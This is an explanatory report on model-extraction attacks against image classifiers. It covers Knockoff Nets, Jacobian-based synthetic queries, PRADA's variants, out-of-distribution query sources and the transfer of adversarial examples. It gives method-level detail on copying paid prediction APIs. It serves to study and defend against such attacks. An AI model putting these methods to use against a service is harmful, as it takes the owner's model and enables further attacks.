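# Out-of-distribution queries in model stealing, and whether they work beyond deep networks

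## How a model is copied through its prediction interface

Model stealing, or model extraction, means copying a machine-learning model that is accessible only by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. A company that sells predictions trains a classifier, keeps it on its own servers and lets customers submit inputs through a web interface (an API), usually for a fee per query. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this business as machine learning as a service. The customer never sees the model's parameters or training data, but each answer carries some information about the model, and a customer who collects enough answers can train a second model to give much the same ones.

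To copy a model through its prediction interface, the copier has to send it inputs, but usually does not have the owner's training data. Much research therefore concerns out-of-distribution queries, which come from a source other than the training data, such as pictures of furniture sent to a bird classifier, or random noise. These queries can work surprisingly well against deep neural networks. Whether they also work against simpler models is less settled, and depends partly on what counts as a copy.

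### The loop of query, answer and training

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, gave the best-known version of the method, and one of their examples shows the whole procedure. The owner's model recognises 200 species of bird. To build it, the owner needs about 6,000 photographs that experts have labelled by species, and then has to choose a network design and train it. The finished model takes a photograph and returns 200 probabilities, one per species, which add up to one. The copier does not know the design or the training photographs, and does not even need to know that the 200 classes are birds. The copying goes like this:

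1. The copier gathers a large collection of unlabelled images.
2. The copier sends one of them to the model and records the 200 probabilities that come back.
3. The copier repeats this until the money, the time or the permitted number of queries runs out.
4. The copier trains a new network on the recorded pairs, so that for each image its 200 probabilities come close to the recorded ones.

Both models were tested on bird photographs held back from training. The original classified 76.5% of them correctly and the copy 68.0%, according to figures from the experiment quoted in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019). The copy's relative accuracy, which is its accuracy divided by the original's, was 0.89×. The copier had sent the original general photographs, very few of them of birds.

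Terminology varies between papers, so this report uses the following terms. The *target model* is the model the copier wants to reproduce, also called the victim or the oracle. The *clone* is the model trained on the target's answers, also called the knockoff, substitute or surrogate model. The *query set* is the set of inputs the copier sends, and the *transfer set* is the query set together with the target's answers. Some papers call the query set "surrogate data", which is easy to confuse with the surrogate model. The *query budget* is the number of queries the copier may send.

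Interfaces differ in how much they return. A *soft label* is the full list of class probabilities, and a *hard label* is only the name of the top-ranked class. Some interfaces return something in between, such as the top class with its probability or the top five classes with theirs. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that the commercial services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision probabilities. Google let model owners charge others for predictions, with a minimum of 50 cents per 1,000 queries. At that price, the 100,000 queries that Atli and colleagues sent when they repeated the bird experiment would have cost 50 dollars.

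*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses Knockoff Nets and a plain query-then-train attack as its two standard ways of copying a model.

### What the clone learns to minimise

Training needs a number that measures how far the clone's answers are from the target's. The usual choice is the cross-entropy. Let the copier send $B$ queries to a target with $K$ classes, let $y_{i,k}$ be the probability the target gives class $k$ on query $i$, and let $\hat{y}_{i,k}$ be the clone's probability for the same class. The loss is then

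$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_{i,k}\,\log \hat{y}_{i,k}$$

and training adjusts the clone's parameters to make $L$ as small as possible.

Suppose there are three species instead of 200, and the target returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for some image. A clone that has learned nothing and gives each species one third has a loss of 1.10 on that image (with natural logarithms). A clone that returns exactly 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.80, the lowest possible. That 0.80 comes from the target's own uncertainty, which the clone cannot change, so Orekondy and colleagues can equally describe the training as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

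With hard labels the same formula applies, but the target's answer becomes 1 for the top species and 0 for the others. The clone that returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 now has a loss of 0.36, which falls towards zero as the 0.7 rises towards 1. Training therefore pushes the clone to put nearly all its probability on one species, even when the target gave that species a probability well below 1, and provides no information about which species came second. This lost detail may matter a good deal when the image shows no bird, because no species is correct and the top one alone conveys little of what the target computed.

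### Why people copy models, and three aims

*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) divides copiers by motive. Some want the model itself, so that they can stop paying for queries or avoid the cost of collecting labelled data and training a model from scratch. Others want to prepare a further attack, most commonly with adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a classifier go wrong. Such changes are much easier to find with access to the model's parameters, so the attacker finds them on a copy and then tries them on the target. A spammer could study a copied spam filter in this way. Copying can also be a first step towards learning about private training data.

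These motives require different kinds of copies. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines three aims, from least to most demanding.

*Task accuracy* is the probability that the clone gives the correct answer on inputs from the target's task. Measuring it requires true labels but not the target's predictions, so a clone scores higher if it corrects the target's mistakes. This is the relevant measure for someone who wants, for example, a free bird classifier.

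*Fidelity* is the probability that the clone and the target give the same answer, right or wrong. A clone's fidelity can differ from its accuracy. If the target gets 900 of 1,000 test photographs right, a clone that gets all 1,000 right has an accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 90%. A clone that repeats every answer of the target, including the mistakes, has an accuracy of 90% and a fidelity of 100%. Someone preparing adversarial examples would choose the second clone, because they are looking for the target's mistakes.

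*Functional equivalence* means that the clone and the target agree on every input. Their parameters can differ, and for many networks, inputs and outputs are not enough to determine the parameters. For example, in a network of rectified linear units (which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged), doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out does not change any prediction.

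A copy's fidelity, or how often it agrees with its target, depends on which inputs are tested. Tramèr and colleagues therefore measure disagreement both on test data that resemble the training data and on points drawn uniformly from the whole input space. Jagielski and colleagues showed how much the results can differ using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They gave a hypothetical copier the target's training procedure, random starting values and data order, so the only remaining differences came from tiny irregularities in the graphics processor's calculations. The clone and target did the task about equally well and agreed on 93.7% of the test pictures, but they agreed on only 65.7% of images made of uniformly random pixels.

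The aims also need different queries. For task accuracy, copiers usually want a large, varied query set that gets the target to predict all its classes. For adversarial examples, they want to find the boundaries between classes, so they may start from a few real training images and alter them step by step. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences, notes that clones made for adversarial examples have much lower classification accuracy than those made for task accuracy. Researchers often judge clones made for adversarial examples by transferability, the share of adversarial examples made on the clone that also fool the target.

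Extracting a functionally equivalent copy requires queries computed for the particular kind of model. A network of rectified linear units is piecewise linear, so along a straight line through the input space its output bends wherever a unit switches on or off. Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights of networks with one hidden layer by searching for these bends and comparing the slopes on either side. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) developed the idea further and recovered parameters to floating-point precision. Both attacks need very precise outputs. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some two-layer networks of width $3k$ require on the order of $p^k$ queries, whatever the method, where $p$ is the number of values each input feature can take. Such a network can return zero everywhere except on a fraction $p^{-k}$ of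 its inputs, which the copier has to find. With 256 brightness levels per pixel and $k = 10$, this takes about $10^{24}$ queries. These networks were constructed for the proof, and nobody suggests that ordinary trained models resemble them.

Success rates from different papers are often not comparable because the attacks have different goals. Knockoff Nets pursues task accuracy, whereas the exact methods for simpler models, such as equation-solving and path-finding, pursue functional equivalence. A score of 0.89× for Knockoff Nets and 100% for an exact method therefore don't show which attack is better. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) collected 97 papers on stealing model behaviour, 47 of them on image classifiers, and concluded that even among the attacks on image classifiers, only a small fraction can be compared with each other.

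### Distillation and active learning

The training method used in copying comes from knowledge distillation, which compresses a large model (the teacher) into a smaller one (the student). In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), the student learns from a softened version of the teacher's probabilities. The engineer softens them by dividing the teacher's raw scores by a number $T$, the temperature, which makes the small probabilities larger and easier to learn from. The engineer normally uses the original training set and adds a second term to the loss that rewards the student for predicting the true labels. The copier has no true labels, no training set and no access to the teacher's internals, including the raw scores. Of these, the raw scores are the easiest to do without, and the training set is much harder to replace. If the target returns full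 probabilities $p_k$, the copier can compute $p_k^{1/T}$ for each class and rescale the results to add up to one, which gives exactly the softened probabilities. Jagielski and colleagues did this with $T = 1.5$ in their attack.

Active learning is the study of how to learn from few labels by choosing which examples to have labelled. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, explain the benefit of choosing with points on a line, where everything left of an unknown threshold belongs to one class and everything right of it to the other. Placing the threshold within a thousandth of the interval takes on the order of 1,000 randomly drawn labelled points, but only about ten if the learner chooses the points, because each question can halve the remaining interval. The copier is in a similar position, with the target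 model in place of the human annotator. However, the copier has to assemble a pool of inputs without knowing the training data, whereas an ordinary active learner chooses from a pool of examples of the task. The target also returns probabilities for any input in the right format, including meaningless ones that a human annotator could do little with.

A copier whose pool contains the right images can need very few queries. For a task of reading house numbers, Jagielski and colleagues gave a copier the target's training images without their labels. They combined a few answers from the target with a method that also learns from unlabelled images. With only 250 queries, the clone reached 95.8% accuracy, against 97.4% for the target. A copier with unrelated images cannot count on this method, because its unlabelled images contain no examples of the task.

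### The families of model

Most of these experiments use deep networks. The other model families store what they have learned quite differently, which affects what a query can reveal about them.

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a learned weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold, so a flat surface separates the classes. Logistic regression, one of the most widely used linear models, also converts the sum into a probability.

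Kernel machines, such as kernel support vector machines, compare the input with stored training examples and add up the weighted similarities. With the popular radial basis function kernel, similarity falls quickly with distance, and the boundary between classes can curve.

A decision tree tests one feature of the input at a time, such as whether income exceeds some amount, until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Ensembles such as random forests combine the outputs of many trees by voting or averaging.

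Deep networks pass the input through several layers of learned transformations. The earlier layers build an internal representation of the input, and the last layer produces the class probabilities. Researchers call this representation pretrained features when the network has learned it on a large general dataset before being adapted to a task.

A clone doesn't have to belong to the same model family as its target, though it may help if it does. Tramèr and colleagues copied a multiclass logistic regression that had 530 parameters and was trained on census data. A clone from the same family needed 530 queries to match the target on every tested input. A neural network with 1,000 hidden units, given ten times as many queries, agreed with the target on 99.5% of inputs, and its probabilities were noticeably further from the target's than the first clone's were.

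## What counts as an out-of-distribution query

In the notation of Orekondy and colleagues, the target's training data come from a probability distribution $P_V$ and the copier's queries from a distribution $P_A$. The queries are in-distribution if $P_A = P_V$ and out-of-distribution otherwise.

The definition is broad. For a bird classifier, both television static and photographs of the same 200 species from a different camera are out-of-distribution. The definition applies to sources rather than single inputs, so a collection of holiday photographs is still a different source even if it includes a picture that would fit in the bird dataset.

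Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, in their survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), borrow a more detailed description from transfer learning, the study of how to reuse what a model learned on one task for another. In transfer learning, a domain consists of a feature space, which is the set of possible inputs (for example, every colour image of a certain size), and the probability of each input in that space. A copier usually has to send queries from the target's feature space, because the target will not accept others. Most out-of-distribution queries therefore differ from the training data only in how probable each input is.

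### Five kinds of query

Natural data from a related domain come closest to the training data. Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018), in *Copycat CNN*, trained a target to recognise pedestrian crossings in satellite images of Europe and copied it with satellite images of America and Asia. To do this, a copier has to know what the target is for and find unlabelled examples of the same kind. Such examples are easy to find for street scenes, but may be difficult or expensive to get for, say, medical scans.

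To query with natural data from an unrelated domain, the copier only has to know that the target accepts images and have a large public collection of them. The usual choice is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Correia-Silva and colleagues sent about 3.4 million images, nearly all from a larger version of ImageNet, to several targets, including a Microsoft service that recognises emotions in faces. The service required the position of the face in each image, but many images had no face, so the researchers marked the whole of every image as a face. Some knowledge of the task can still help. For their own facial-expression target, whose training photographs were mostly greyscale, they converted the query images to greyscale because colour images had made a clone about 2% less accurate.

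The copier can also make synthetic inputs from a few real examples, called seeds. After training a first clone on the target's answers to the seeds, the copier uses it to calculate small changes that push the seeds towards a boundary between classes. The copier then sends the changed seeds to the target as new queries. Training on the answers corrects the clone where it is least reliable. This method requires knowing what the task is, because the seeds must be real examples of it or close imitations.

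Generating random noise requires only the input format, such as the image size and the range of pixel values. For a text model, the equivalent is a string of random words, which requires a vocabulary. According to the 2022 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues, Roberts and colleagues tried noise from five probability distributions, including the uniform, the normal and the Ising model, in which neighbouring values tend to agree. Noise almost never resembles the training data. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) estimates the chance that a random input is in-distribution at one in ten million for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For the text task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it estimates one in 10,000.

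Finally, a generator, usually a neural network, can produce the queries. In some attacks, the copier trains the generator during the attack, rewarding it for inputs on which the clone and the target disagree. The copier then needs no data but a great many queries. Shafran and colleagues calculate the costs of one such attack at 20 million queries. In other attacks, the copier uses a generator that someone else has trained. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to make pictures that approximate the domain of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and they count these pictures as artificial. However, a copier must find out what the domain is before approximating it, and Stable Diffusion had itself learned from real images.

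In the same paper, Oliynyk and colleagues classified 44 papers on copying image classifiers by the data they used. Unrelated natural data appeared in 49% of them, original data in 33%, artificial data in 27% and related natural data in 18%. Some papers used several kinds. The researchers argue that related natural data, the least studied, may be the most threatening because images related to a task are now easy to collect. They classify attacks that grow queries from seeds by the type of seed, even if the seeds make up less than 5% of the data.

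### Where the three founding attacks belong

That rule matters for three of the works that later research builds on. *Practical Black-Box Attacks Against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2017) and *PRADA* (Juuti et al., 2019) mostly start from small sets of in-distribution seeds and alter the images to move away from them. Knockoff Nets starts from unrelated photographs and leaves them unaltered. *I Stolenly Swear* (Oliynyk et al.) accordingly lists the attacks from the first two papers under original data, and Knockoff Nets under data from outside the problem domain.

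What counts as an out-of-distribution query is not quite settled. In their 2022 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues say that Papernot and colleagues copied a classifier of handwritten digits using digits they had made themselves, assuming the original data were unavailable. These digits were related to the original data but were not part of it.

All three works use out-of-distribution queries in the strict sense, since a digit altered to confuse a clone does not come from the source that supplied the training digits. But grouping them together obscures a large difference in what the copier starts with. A copier that starts with seeds already has examples of the task, and the target's answers to them stay in the transfer set. A good clone made this way is therefore little evidence that unrelated inputs would have been enough.

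### Measuring overlap by class names

To show how unrelated their photographs were, Orekondy and colleagues compared class names. Let $K$ be the set of the target's classes and $Z$ the set of categories in the query collection. The overlap is

$$100 \times \frac{|K \cap Z|}{|K|}$$

or the percentage of the target's classes that also occur in the collection. They calculated it for four targets and two collections, ImageNet and a part of OpenImages with 550,000 photographs in 600 categories. The numbers of shared classes in brackets follow from the percentages.

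| Target | Classes | Overlap with ImageNet | Overlap with OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (general objects) | 256 | 42% (about 108) | 44% (about 113) |
| Indoor67 (indoor scenes) | 67 | 15% (10) | 6% (4) |
| CUBS200 (bird species) | 200 | 1% (2) | 0.5% (1) |
| Diabetic5 (grades of diabetic eye disease) | 5 | 0% | 0% |

Orekondy and colleagues describe any overlap here as coincidental. The figures are useful as a rough warning that a clone of the Caltech256 target, unlike a clone of the retina classifier, was trained partly on ordinary examples of the task.

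The measure is the share of the target's classes that appear in the collection, regardless of the collection's size, so it can be much higher than the share of queries that show something from the task. When Atli and colleagues repeated the experiment, they sent 100 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. If each shared class corresponds to one category, about 11% of those queries showed a Caltech256 object, although the overlap is 42%, and only 0.2% showed one of the 200 bird species. The gap is much wider for a pool of 2.2 million images that Orekondy and colleagues also built, by merging the training data of all four targets with the two public collections. The pool's overlap with every target is 100%, but the bird classifier's 6,000 or so training photographs make up less than 0.3% of it.

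Comparing category names also misses resemblance. A photograph of a bird outside the 200 species adds nothing to the overlap, but it shows feathers, a beak and probably a branch, so a bird classifier's output for it is still informative. The measure cannot distinguish between degrees of strangeness either. Random noise has no categories, so its overlap with the retina classifier is 0%, the same as ImageNet's.

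### Cases that strain the definition

CIFAR-10 is the most awkward example and also the most common. Oliynyk and colleagues found that 38 of their 47 papers on image classifiers used it to train a target model. Its ten classes are animals and vehicles. Atli and colleagues say that it shares no labels with ImageNet, which is true if one compares the class names literally. But CIFAR-10 has one class for all dogs, while ImageNet has separate classes for many breeds. If a breed counted as a match for "dog", and likewise for the other classes, most of CIFAR-10 would overlap with ImageNet.

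Correia-Silva and colleagues ran into the same problem. They trained a target on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and treated ImageNet as data from outside the problem domain. For data from inside it, they used STL-10, another set of object photographs, after removing the one class in each dataset that the other lacked. The clone trained on ImageNet reached 94.0% accuracy, against 90.0% for the one trained on STL-10. A larger query set may explain some of this, but ImageNet also contains many images of dogs, ships and lorries, which are among the target's classes.

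ImageNet is still out-of-distribution for a CIFAR-10 target. Atli and colleagues point out that many benchmark datasets have recognisable characteristics, and that even the cars in CIFAR-10 differ from those in ImageNet. But the two datasets share much of their subject matter, so successfully copying a CIFAR-10 classifier with ImageNet images is weak evidence that unrelated images are enough to steal a model.

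The retina classifier presents the opposite difficulty. ImageNet photographs have nothing to do with grading eye disease, and the two sets of labels don't overlap. But Orekondy and colleagues built all four of their targets, including the retina classifier, from networks already trained on ImageNet, so the copier was sending it the kind of photograph it was first trained on. The queries are out-of-distribution relative to the retina images but in-distribution relative to the earlier training data. The usual definition refers only to the data for the task itself, so the queries count as out-of-distribution, but this leaves out a connection that may help explain why the copying works.

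How some queries are classified depends on convention. Suppose a researcher splits a dataset in two, trains the target on one half and sends it the other. Strictly, these queries are in-distribution, since both halves have the same source, and Oliynyk and colleagues classify them as original data. They acknowledge that others reserve that term for the exact examples used in training. They also classify two kinds of attack as data-free. In one, the copier uses no real data at any stage. In the other, the copier trains a generator on real, unrelated images and then trains the clone only on the generator's output. They concede that the second kind requires the same data as sending the unrelated images directly.

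### Competing vocabularies

Correia-Silva and colleagues used the terms "problem domain" and "non-problem domain" data in 2018, and Oliynyk and colleagues built their classification around them. Problem-domain data have the same context as the training data but a different distribution, while non-problem-domain data differ in both. Both kinds are out-of-distribution, but the scheme usefully separates the American pedestrian crossings, which are problem-domain, from the furniture, which is not. It works less well for mixed collections. Some researchers remove the classes that overlap with the target's, and others leave them in and report how many there are. Oliynyk and colleagues classified both as non-problem-domain, because in every such paper more than half the images were unrelated. The Caltech256 experiment, with its 42% overlap, therefore has the same label as the retina experiment.

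Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, classify the copier instead of the data. A "distribution-aware" copier sends queries that share semantic content with the target's training data, and a "knowledge-limited" copier sends queries whose content is disjoint from it. The names are slightly misleading, because the test is what the pictures show. The copier with American crossings is therefore distribution-aware even though it uses a different distribution, and a copier that knows exactly what a retina classifier does can still count as knowledge-limited because it has no retina images. The paper leaves aside queries that the copier crafts or adapts during the attack, so the two terms do not cover attacks that grow inputs from seeds.

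Shafran and colleagues stick to the terms "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution", and admit that, like others in the field, they use them loosely. They formally define out-of-distribution data broadly, as any data from a different distribution. But in their introduction they use the term for data from a "different, yet similar" distribution, which would exclude random noise. When they describe the copier's resources, they use it for data from an unrelated distribution, which would exclude the American crossings.

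## Synthetic queries grown from a few real examples

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard way of growing thousands of queries from a few seeds. Papernot and colleagues wanted adversarial examples for a neural network that they could only query, and which returned only hard labels. Earlier methods required either the network's parameters or a large labelled dataset for training a stand-in. They trained the stand-in on the labels the network returned for their queries.

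An attacker has to choose which inputs to query, because a greyscale picture of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take $256^{784}$ forms, far too many to query them all. Papernot and colleagues tried random noise, but clones trained on the answers failed to learn, probably because noise does not resemble the inputs the target was built for. They therefore started with a few real examples and generated synthetic queries from them.

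### How the seeds multiply

The procedure has five steps, and the last three repeat:

1. The copier collects a small set of seeds, $S_0$, such as ten pictures of each digit.
2. The copier chooses a design for the clone, usually a convolutional network if the inputs are images.
3. The copier sends the inputs in the current set to the target and records the labels.
4. The copier trains the clone on the labelled set.
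5. The copier makes one altered version of each input, adds these to the set and returns to step 3.

The alterations depend on the clone's Jacobian, a table of its sensitivities. If the clone $F$ has $K$ classes and each input has $M$ features, the Jacobian $J_F(x)$ has $K$ rows and $M$ columns. The entry in row $j$ and column $i$ is $\partial F_j/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the clone's probability for class $j$ changes as feature $i$ increases. The copier can calculate it because the clone's parameters are known. For each input, the copier takes the row for the class that the target assigned, keeps only the signs, and moves every feature by a fixed step $\lambda$:

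$$S_{\rho+1} = \{\,x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\,\} \cup S_\rho$$

Here $\rho$ counts the rounds, $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the target's hard label for $x$, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ replaces each number with +1, −1 or 0.

Suppose that inputs have two features, that there are two classes, A and B, and that the clone currently gives class A the probability

$$F_A(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(4x_1-2x_2-1)}}$$

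The target labels the input (0.5, 0.3) as A, and the clone also labels it A, with a probability of 0.60. The Jacobian's row for A is (0.96, −0.48), so the signs are (+1, −1). With $\lambda = 0.1$, the new input is (0.6, 0.2).

At this new point the clone's probability for A is 0.73, so the step has moved the input deeper into class A, away from the boundary. This step follows the formula as Papernot and colleagues printed it. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes the same method using the gradient of the clone's loss, which reverses the signs. The input then moves to (0.4, 0.4), where the clone gives A a probability of 0.45 and so predicts B. If the target still labels this point A, the clone's boundary is in the wrong place, and training on that label helps correct it.

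Papernot and colleagues got better results by reversing the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds, so that they used both directions. After nine rounds against a neural network that read digits, the clone's fidelity on test images was 89.3%, compared with 78.0% without the reversals. They suggest that repeated steps in one direction push pixels beyond the permitted range, where they have to be cut back. Another possible reason, based on the example above, is that only one of the two directions leads towards the boundary.

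Since the set doubles each round, $n$ seeds become $n \cdot 2^{\rho}$ queries after $\rho$ rounds. A hundred seeds become 6,400 queries after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. To limit the number of queries, the copier can let the set double for the first $\sigma$ rounds and then alter only $\kappa$ randomly chosen inputs per round, for a total of $n \cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$. With $\sigma = 3$ and $\kappa = 400$, ten rounds take 3,600 queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) limits queries in the same way. Combined with the sign reversal, this gave a fidelity of 82.9% in the nine-round test, still higher than the original method achieved with far more queries.

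### A mediocre clone can be good enough

For their main experiment, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset to MetaMind, an online service that automatically trained a neural network on them. This target network was 95.0% accurate. One set of seeds was 150 MNIST test images. In case these resembled the training images too closely, the researchers also drew 100 digits of their own on a laptop trackpad.

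Over six rounds, the accuracy of the clone grown from MNIST images rose from 24.9% to 81.2%, and that of the clone grown from the trackpad digits rose from 18.7% to 67.0%. Both final accuracies are low for digit recognition, but the clones only had to match the target's decision boundaries closely enough for adversarial examples to transfer.

They made the adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the clone's loss. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the target misclassified 84.2% of the pictures made with the first clone and 78.7% of those made with the second. The second clone was 14 points less accurate than the first, but its transferability was less than 6 points lower.

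A clone's accuracy was just as weakly linked to the success of its adversarial examples on GTSRB, a German dataset of 43 kinds of traffic sign. Two clones grown from 1,000 seeds reached 71.4% accuracy, and one grown from 500 seeds reached 60.1%. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, between 64% and 69% of each clone's adversarial examples fooled the target, and the least accurate clone did at least as well as the others.

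These rates depend heavily on $\varepsilon$, the limit on how much the attacker may change the picture. Against a digit classifier that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, transferability was 22% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and 85% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Oliynyk and colleagues found limits from 0.01 to 0.9 in the papers they reviewed, and concluded that transferability scores cannot be used to compare the attacks.

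Papernot and colleagues also concluded that the clone's design made little difference, but some of their results support this less clearly. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, a clone with the same design as the target had a transferability of 76%, while eight other designs ranged from 43% to 66%. The target does not have to be a neural network, and they also tried decision trees and other models as targets. The clone, however, has to be differentiable because otherwise it would have no Jacobian.

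### PRADA's improved attacks

Juuti and colleagues reworked the attack and proposed a way to detect it. Their attacker knows what the classes mean, has ten real images of each, and normally knows the target's design. The targets were small networks trained from scratch, which reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST and 95% on GTSRB.

Papernot and colleagues had trained the clone with a fixed learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update, and only ten passes through the data per round. Juuti and colleagues instead used cross-validation to search for the best values of both. They divided the labelled seeds into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. They also used dropout, which switches off random units during training to make the network less likely to memorise its examples.

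Juuti and colleagues also changed the queries. The original method always moves an input towards the nearest other class, so if the clone changes little between rounds, the new inputs start to overlap and the target's answers add little information. They instead picked a class at random and moved the input towards it in several small steps, recalculating the gradient each time. This explores more directions and can produce several new inputs from one.

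They also tried a much cruder method that does not use the clone. For colour images, it shifts each colour channel by the same random amount across the whole picture, and for greyscale images it makes the picture lighter or darker.

The table compares these attacks with two earlier ones. Fidelity is measured on test images, with every class counting equally. Targeted transferability is the share of adversarial examples that make the target choose a particular wrong class, which is harder than making it choose just any wrong class. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues uses no real images. It starts from random inputs and searches between them for the decision boundary.

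| Attack | Fidelity, digits | Targeted transferability, digits | Fidelity, signs | Targeted transferability, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Real seeds only* | | | | |
| Papernot and colleagues | 40.0% | 1.2% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Juuti and colleagues | 82.9% | 6.5% | 32.0% | 16.9% |
| *About 100,000 queries* | | | | |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 6.3% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Papernot and colleagues | 95.1% | 10.6% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
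| Juuti and colleagues, random class | 97.9% | 39.3% | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Juuti and colleagues, colour shift | – | – | 62.5% | 27.5% |

Juuti and colleagues report gains over earlier attacks of up to 46 percentage points in prediction accuracy and 29 to 44 points in transferability. No single attack achieved both on the traffic signs. The colour shifts produced the 46-point gain, which is strictly speaking a gain in fidelity, but made targeted transferability worse than with the original method. The random-class attack produced the gains in transferability. On the digits, fidelity was already 95.1% and had little room to improve.

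Juuti and colleagues' score of 16.9% for the original method on traffic signs is far below the 60% to 71% accuracy that Papernot and colleagues reported. Juuti and colleagues used fewer seeds and a stricter measure. They also point out that GTSRB contains up to 30 photographs of the same physical sign, and that they, unlike Papernot and colleagues, made sure no sign appeared in both the seeds and the test images. The earlier test may therefore have been easier.

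### What drove the gains

Much of the improvement came from training the clone better. With better training settings and no synthetic queries, fidelity on the digits rose from 40.0% to 82.9%. Juuti and colleagues also combined the tuned training with the original way of making queries, which roughly shows how much each change contributed. On the traffic signs, fidelity was then 39.6%, about halfway between the original attack and the colour shifts. Targeted transferability was 59.3% on the signs and 28.3% on the digits. These figures suggest that training accounts for roughly 40% to 60% of the main gains, though they come from separate runs.

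The new queries account for the rest, but which ones worked depended on the task and the aim. Larger steps improved both measures on the digits, but on the traffic signs they improved transferability and reduced fidelity. Colour shifts helped with the signs, perhaps because the photographs vary widely in contrast. On the digits, shifting the brightness reduced fidelity by 7 points and targeted transferability by 22.

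Attacks needed far fewer queries with real images than with synthetic ones. With 50 real images per class and no synthetic queries, fidelity reached 93% on the digits after 500 queries and 47% on the signs after 2,150. The random-class attack, starting from 430 real images, needed about 110,000 queries to do as well on the signs. Juuti and colleagues conclude that natural seeds are necessary for high fidelity.

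Seeing the target's full probabilities (soft labels) instead of only its top class (hard labels) made surprisingly little difference to fidelity, improving it by at most 3 points in the tests with real images only. Soft labels helped more with adversarial examples. With 50 images per class, they raised targeted transferability on the signs from 25% to 35%.

Juuti and colleagues found that the clone's design mattered more than Papernot and colleagues had suggested. They paired five designs of increasing complexity as targets and clones. In 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs, fewer adversarial examples transferred than when the designs matched, and in 11 of them transferability fell by more than half. For fidelity, the clone almost always needed only to be at least as complex as the target.

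### Comparison with Knockoff Nets on task accuracy

Critics of these attacks usually point to their need for real seed examples. *HODA* (2021), a paper on detecting model stealing, describes both the original attack and PRADA's version as requiring samples from the target's training distribution. Atli and colleagues likewise note that Knockoff Nets, which needs no such samples, assumes a weaker attacker.

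This criticism is partly right. The trackpad digits did not come from MNIST, so the seeds do not have to share the training data's source, although the clone grown from them was less accurate. But most tasks have no such easy substitute. Retina scans, for example, cannot be drawn convincingly by hand. Some later descriptions overstate the requirement. *DeepTracer* (2025) assumes that the copier has part of the original training set, which Papernot and colleagues did not use.

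A larger query budget doesn't necessarily help either. When *MAZE* (2020) repeated the original attack with 100 seeds, the clone's accuracy stopped improving after six rounds. Juuti and colleagues saw fidelity on random inputs level off at the same point. They attributed this to the method's tendency to produce overlapping queries.

Another objection is that the attacks work only on small problems. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes their success as limited to small datasets and calls Knockoff Nets more effective. That description fits the early evidence, which came from small networks and the small images of MNIST and GTSRB.

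More recent results are less one-sided. Researchers still use PRADA's random-class attack to test defences, for example in *RADEP* (2025), although *D-ADD* excludes this whole family of attacks because it focuses on clones that do the target's task. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025), a paper on watermarks that carry over into stolen models, ran the random-class attack and Knockoff Nets against the same targets. The table gives the accuracy of clones of its CIFAR-10 target, which was 91.4% accurate, for three sources of query images. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

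| Source of query images | Knockoff Nets | Random-class attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.4% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.9% | 75.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 83.2% | 77.2% |

Knockoff Nets produced the more accurate clone each time. Its clone gained 6 points when the source changed from TinyImageNet to CIFAR-10, whose images are the target's own kind, while the random-class attack's clone gained half a point. Altering the images may have removed much of what made the CIFAR-10 pictures useful.

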